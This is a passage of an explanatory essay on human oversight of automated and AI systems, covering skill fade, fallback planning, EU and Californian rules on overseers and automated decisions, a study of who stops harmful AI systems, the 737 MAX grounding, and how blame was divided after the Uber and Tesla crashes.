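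(60 − 30) × £500 − £9,000 = £6,000

per 1,000 claims, so a changeover that costs £30,000 pays for itself after 5,000 claims. If the staff are now out of practice and would make 45 errors, the result is

(60 − 45) × £500 − £9,000 = −£1,500,

and switching off never pays. The insurer is then stuck with software that is twice as bad as its staff once were, and keeping it on is the cheaper choice. (The figures are invented.)

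It helps to agree on an error rate at which to switch the system off, ideally before installation, when the organisation can still measure how well its staff do unaided. Without an agreed rate, a slow decline in the system's accuracy may never prompt a decision, because each month looks much like the last. Somebody also has to keep checking a sample of the system's work against the correct answers.

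### Is practice worth its cost?

Patients will still need somebody to treat them during an AI outage, even if some doctors and investors are right to doubt that human skill will be worth preserving as a check on AI. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), predicts that AI alone will outdo doctors in parts of medicine, and that doctors who correct it will make care worse, partly because their skills will have faded. This prediction concerns care while the AI is working. One of the essay's four authors has invested in OpenAI, and most of its evidence comes from simulated cases.

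**Scheduled manual work** is the simplest way to keep people in practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Operators may welcome it, since she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching to manual. The drawback is worse results while the machine is off. In the Polish study, the share of patients found to have adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher in examinations with AI than in those without it in the same months, though that difference could be chance. If it is real, working by hand one day in ten would miss adenomas in about three more patients in every 1,000.

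The Polish centres already had regular days without AI, and detection on those days still fell. If inattention was the cause, more such days may not help. Pilots have a different problem, because they practise the wrong skills. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew by hand while following the display's directions, which exercises the skill that lasts best. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice in navigating and diagnosing faults.

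Another method is to leave the system on but have people judge some cases before they see its answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this may help preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes longer and they did not test the idea. The patient would still benefit from the system's answer.

Drills with the system off take staff time and sometimes require a simulator. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach a process's basic behaviour, but that teaching fast, accurate reactions required a realistic and therefore expensive one. The evidence on whether drills work is discouraging. Seven of the Boeing 747 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues think such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had noted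 that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies.

A drill can test capacity, which is easier to fix than skill. A hospital that works without its software for one morning will find out whether the paper forms exist, whether anyone can open the scans and how long the queue gets. It should choose a quiet morning and be ready to switch the software back on.

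In a partial fallback, staff keep doing the most important work and postpone the rest or do it to a lower standard. The hospital with staff for 1,120 mammogram readings could have two radiologists read each scan for 560 women and postpone reading the other 440. Or it could have one radiologist read each of the 1,000 scans and use the 120 spare readings for second opinions on doubtful ones. The first option delays some diagnoses, and the second will probably miss some cancers. Doctors can weigh these harms more carefully before an outage than during one.

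Leaving part of the automation running within a single task may be riskier than it looks. When the 747 pilots broke off a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds if they steered by hand while the machine controlled the engines and showed them where to steer. With both aids off, they missed two. The evidence is limited to sixteen pilots in one phase of flight, but it favours a fallback that divides the work by case. If the fracture software reads adults' scans and a radiologist reads all the children's, nobody has to work out mid-scan which part the software is still doing.

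## Who may stop the system, and who answers when nobody does?

A hospital with enough radiologists to work without its fracture software may still leave a faulty version running because nobody is sure who is allowed to switch it off. At Davis station, anybody was allowed to stop the escalator, but it was nobody's job to do it. Legislators can deal with both problems in advance by giving particular people the power to stop a system and deciding who must pay or face prosecution when nobody uses that power.

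### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk, among them software for hiring, credit assessment and policing, and AI in medical devices. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply it in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. With fracture software, they might look like this:

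- Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies. The radiologist knows that the software learned mostly from adults and can see when it starts reporting more fractures than usual.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. The radiologist knows whether a score of 90 means that nine such wrists in ten are broken.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
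- Intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

These abilities cover much of what a final human control needs, but the list sets no minimum time for the overseer to act, though the Article's general requirement for effective human oversight may imply one. The list also doesn't define a safe state, which for fracture software depends more on the hospital's radiologists than on the provider.

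The second item is the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of this duty, objects that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An inspector can check whether a manual contains a warning, but can hardly check whether a radiologist was aware of the danger at four in the morning. Awareness may not help much anyway, since urging Mackworth's observers to be attentive made no difference.

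For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the Act also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people each wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly confirm only one in 25. But the resemblance that misled the software may also mislead both people, and then the second check adds little. Lawmakers who consider the requirement disproportionate can waive it for the police and border authorities, although a false match there can deprive someone of their liberty.

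### What the hospital must do

The power to stop a system is of little use to an overseer whose employer gives them no time or authority to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore sets out duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital that deploys a system, for example, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

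The hospital itself must suspend use of the software if it has reason to think that the software may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The hospital has to monitor the software on the basis of the provider's instructions, but if those don't tell it to compare reports with later diagnoses, it may never notice a problem that would require suspension.

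None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would include the fracture software. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week before that day postponed it.

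### When a score is already a decision

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

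Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person who can correct the system. An easy way to try to get round a rule against "solely" automated decisions is to have one company calculate a score and another company's employee sign the decision letter.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered an arrangement of this kind in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) reports that a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA,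 made the decisions.

If the Court had accepted this, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not have explained SCHUFA's score. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's finding that too low a score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

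The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it, because the test is how far the score determines the outcome. It is less clear how often a bank must depart from the scores before it no longer draws strongly on them. A bank could try to avoid the rule by having its staff overrule scores more often, but this would make its lending worse if they had no better information.

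### California's rule on dismissals

California has passed a similar rule that covers only employment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person has to corroborate the decision. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

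National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports that an employee is absent too often. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, a fact the software lacked. The employer then cannot use the report as a reason for dismissal.

But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the software used. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would confirm that the employee had been absent and might approve the dismissal. Employers would therefore be wise to give reviewers more information than the software used, as Allegheny County's hotline staff had.

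The California law does not define "primarily", and an employer may claim that the software was only one consideration among several. Workers will at least learn of some decisions, because the employer has to tell them in writing when it relied primarily on an automated system and whom they can contact. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general or local prosecutors can enforce the rules. The rules do not cover hiring or promotion, which a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have included.

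### What stopped systems that did harm

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out who stops AI systems in practice. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately coded 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Perez excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

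| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer's withdrawal of a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider that cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Of the 241 stops, 13 per cent came from a switch or cut-off in the system itself. The rest required a decision by an organisation. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop had been possible in principle, but usually nobody had the legal authority to order it or carry it out. For physical harm, what was missing was mostly the technology.

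| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

American courts kept using COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Any court could have stopped reading the scores, but no institution had the authority and the duty to review the software and withdraw it. By contrast, a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping centre in 2016 lacked the technology to detect the danger in time.

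The study is a preprint, and some of its figures are less certain than others. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and five needed correction. The definition of a stop was also hard to apply. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete is not supposed to count, and the study leaves out the shopping centre's decision to take its robots off patrol within days, but it counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

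The number of cases with missing legal authority depends heavily on how Perez classified harm from deepfakes and similar content on online platforms. Perez counted this harm as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. If every informational harm counted as a technical gap instead, the legal share of the 632 cases would fall from 80 to 43 per cent, but that classification would go too far the other way. The result for physical harm is less sensitive to this choice, though 18 of its 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and other conversational systems, not machines that move.

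Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. Three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for halting a system while it is running. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities order a suspension. Under the European Act, authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market, but only the overseer and the deployer can halt it while it is running.

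This survey leaves out laws about older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. For narrow systems, those laws may matter more than the ones it covers, because a system built for one task often works in a field that already has a regulator. California, for example, suspended Cruise's permits without needing a general law on AI.

### Grounding the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have long had the power to stop a whole class of machines at once. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the model's second crash. Europe's regulator followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's emergency order took effect immediately, without a court's approval and before investigators had established the cause.

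The order set no date for the aircraft to return. The FAA required evidence that the danger was gone but, as Perez explains, did not make the aircraft's return depend on the end of the accident investigations. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators reviewed the design again. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still needed specified corrections before its next flight.

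These conditions protected passengers from a premature restart and gave Boeing a way to end the ban. A hospital that had suspended its fracture software for reporting fractures in healthy children could set similar conditions. It might require the provider to retrain the software, test the new version on a few hundred children's scans with known diagnoses, and have an independent reviewer check the results. Without such conditions, the hospital might start using the software again simply because its waiting list had grown.

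Grounding every aircraft made sense because they all had the same flight-control software, so a fault in two of them was evidence about the rest. A regulator has a weaker case when the machines differ. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the American government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government issued a second order with the same effect, and some rigs left the Gulf of Mexico. Copies of the same medical software are more like the aircraft, but if a fault is due to one hospital's unusual patients, a national ban may stop copies that work well elsewhere.

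### Do oversight rules protect people or algorithms?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks many rules on human oversight do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack. Research suggests that people cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they overrule it, and requiring their involvement to be meaningful does not make them better at either task.

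Green also argues that these rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, subject to cautionary limits, partly because a judge has other information and can disagree with the score. But if judges cannot recognise a wrong score, their discretion does little to protect the defendant but still gives the court a reason to keep the software. Officials can then blame the algorithm for a bad decision, and its developer can blame the officials.

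The first part of this objection is too sweeping, because people can evidently oversee some algorithms. A minority of the judges in the bail study improved on the algorithm, and the hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low. Still, a legislator who relies on judges' discretion has to write a rule for all judges, including those who would do better to follow the score.

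Green's concern about legitimacy applies whenever people approve a system because somebody is watching it, without asking how well that person does the job, even if some overseers succeed. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

### What would make oversight work?

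Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence counts against badly designed arrangements. Baum and Laux count a person as an overseer only if they have a real capacity to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions. The overseer must have enough power over the system or its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own decisions, and intentions that fit the role. A radiologist who sees only the software's result lacks access to the facts. An exhausted radiologist may have the scan on the screen but lack the self-control to study it.

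This answers the claim that oversight cannot work, but if failed oversight never counts as proper oversight, no experiment can show that oversight fails. The four conditions are useful only if an organisation can check beforehand whether its overseers meet them. The heart-sound experiment shows why this is difficult. Its participants could hear the recordings and were free to reject the advice, yet they followed many wrong recommendations.

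As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it. For a child-welfare hotline, the agency might test its oversight by planting wrong scores among old reports and counting how many its staff caught.

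The two sides could agree on such a test, but they differ on what should happen until someone runs it. Green would bar the algorithm, whereas a law that merely requires an overseer would allow it. His approach is safer if the algorithm is bad, but it delays the benefits if the algorithm is good. The bail algorithm would have done better than most judges, so every year spent on proof and public review would have left defendants with those judges' mistakes.

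Approval in advance also cannot catch a fault that appears later. The hotline's inputs might have been correct when tested and turned to zero a month afterwards. An agency that followed Green's procedure would still need someone to watch for such faults, with the authority to suspend the score.

### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person in charge of a machine also provides somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

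Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447. Attributing either accident only to "human error" leaves out the people who designed the instruments or decided on the training.

The nearest person may deserve the blame for an accident, so testing Elish's idea means comparing how much control each party had with how much blame it received.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software calculated that a collision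 was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it then delayed braking for one second because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. Vasquez got a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez had limited but real control over the car. She had a working brake pedal and the job of watching the road, but for most of the last six seconds before the crash she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The investigators thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

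Uber had more control, but exercised it earlier. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, reduced the crew from two operators to one, and seldom checked the recordings of what operators did. It had also chosen the one-second delay. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour when the software detected the danger, and it hit Herzberg at 39. By a rough calculation, full braking from the moment of detection would have cut the car's speed to below 20.

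The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. They also criticised Arizona's lax supervision of the tests. In 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez acquired a criminal record. Elish's description fits the criminal outcome well, even though Vasquez was at fault, because Uber had given one person a monotonous monitoring task at which attention tends to fade and had done little to check that she was watching.

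### A jury divides the blame

A civil jury in Florida reached a different result in a case against Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving through Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and apparently did not realise that this overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

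Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. The victims' lawyers replied that the company had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads for which it was not designed. On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set the compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

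The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury assigned McGee most of the responsibility, which seems fair for a driver who had stopped looking at the road, but it also held Tesla partly responsible. This is only one verdict, and juries in California had found in Tesla's favour in two Autopilot trials in 2023. The outcome may differ from Tempe partly because the criminal case against Vasquez concerned only her guilt, while the Florida jury could divide responsibility between two parties by percentage.

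How courts divide responsibility also affects what companies build. If McGee had been liable for the entire loss, the case would have given Tesla no financial reason to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads or to check more strictly that drivers were watching. The AI Act imposes its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. Once those duties apply, a hospital will find it harder to blame a radiologist for missing an error if it gave them forty scans an hour and no authority to switch the software off.
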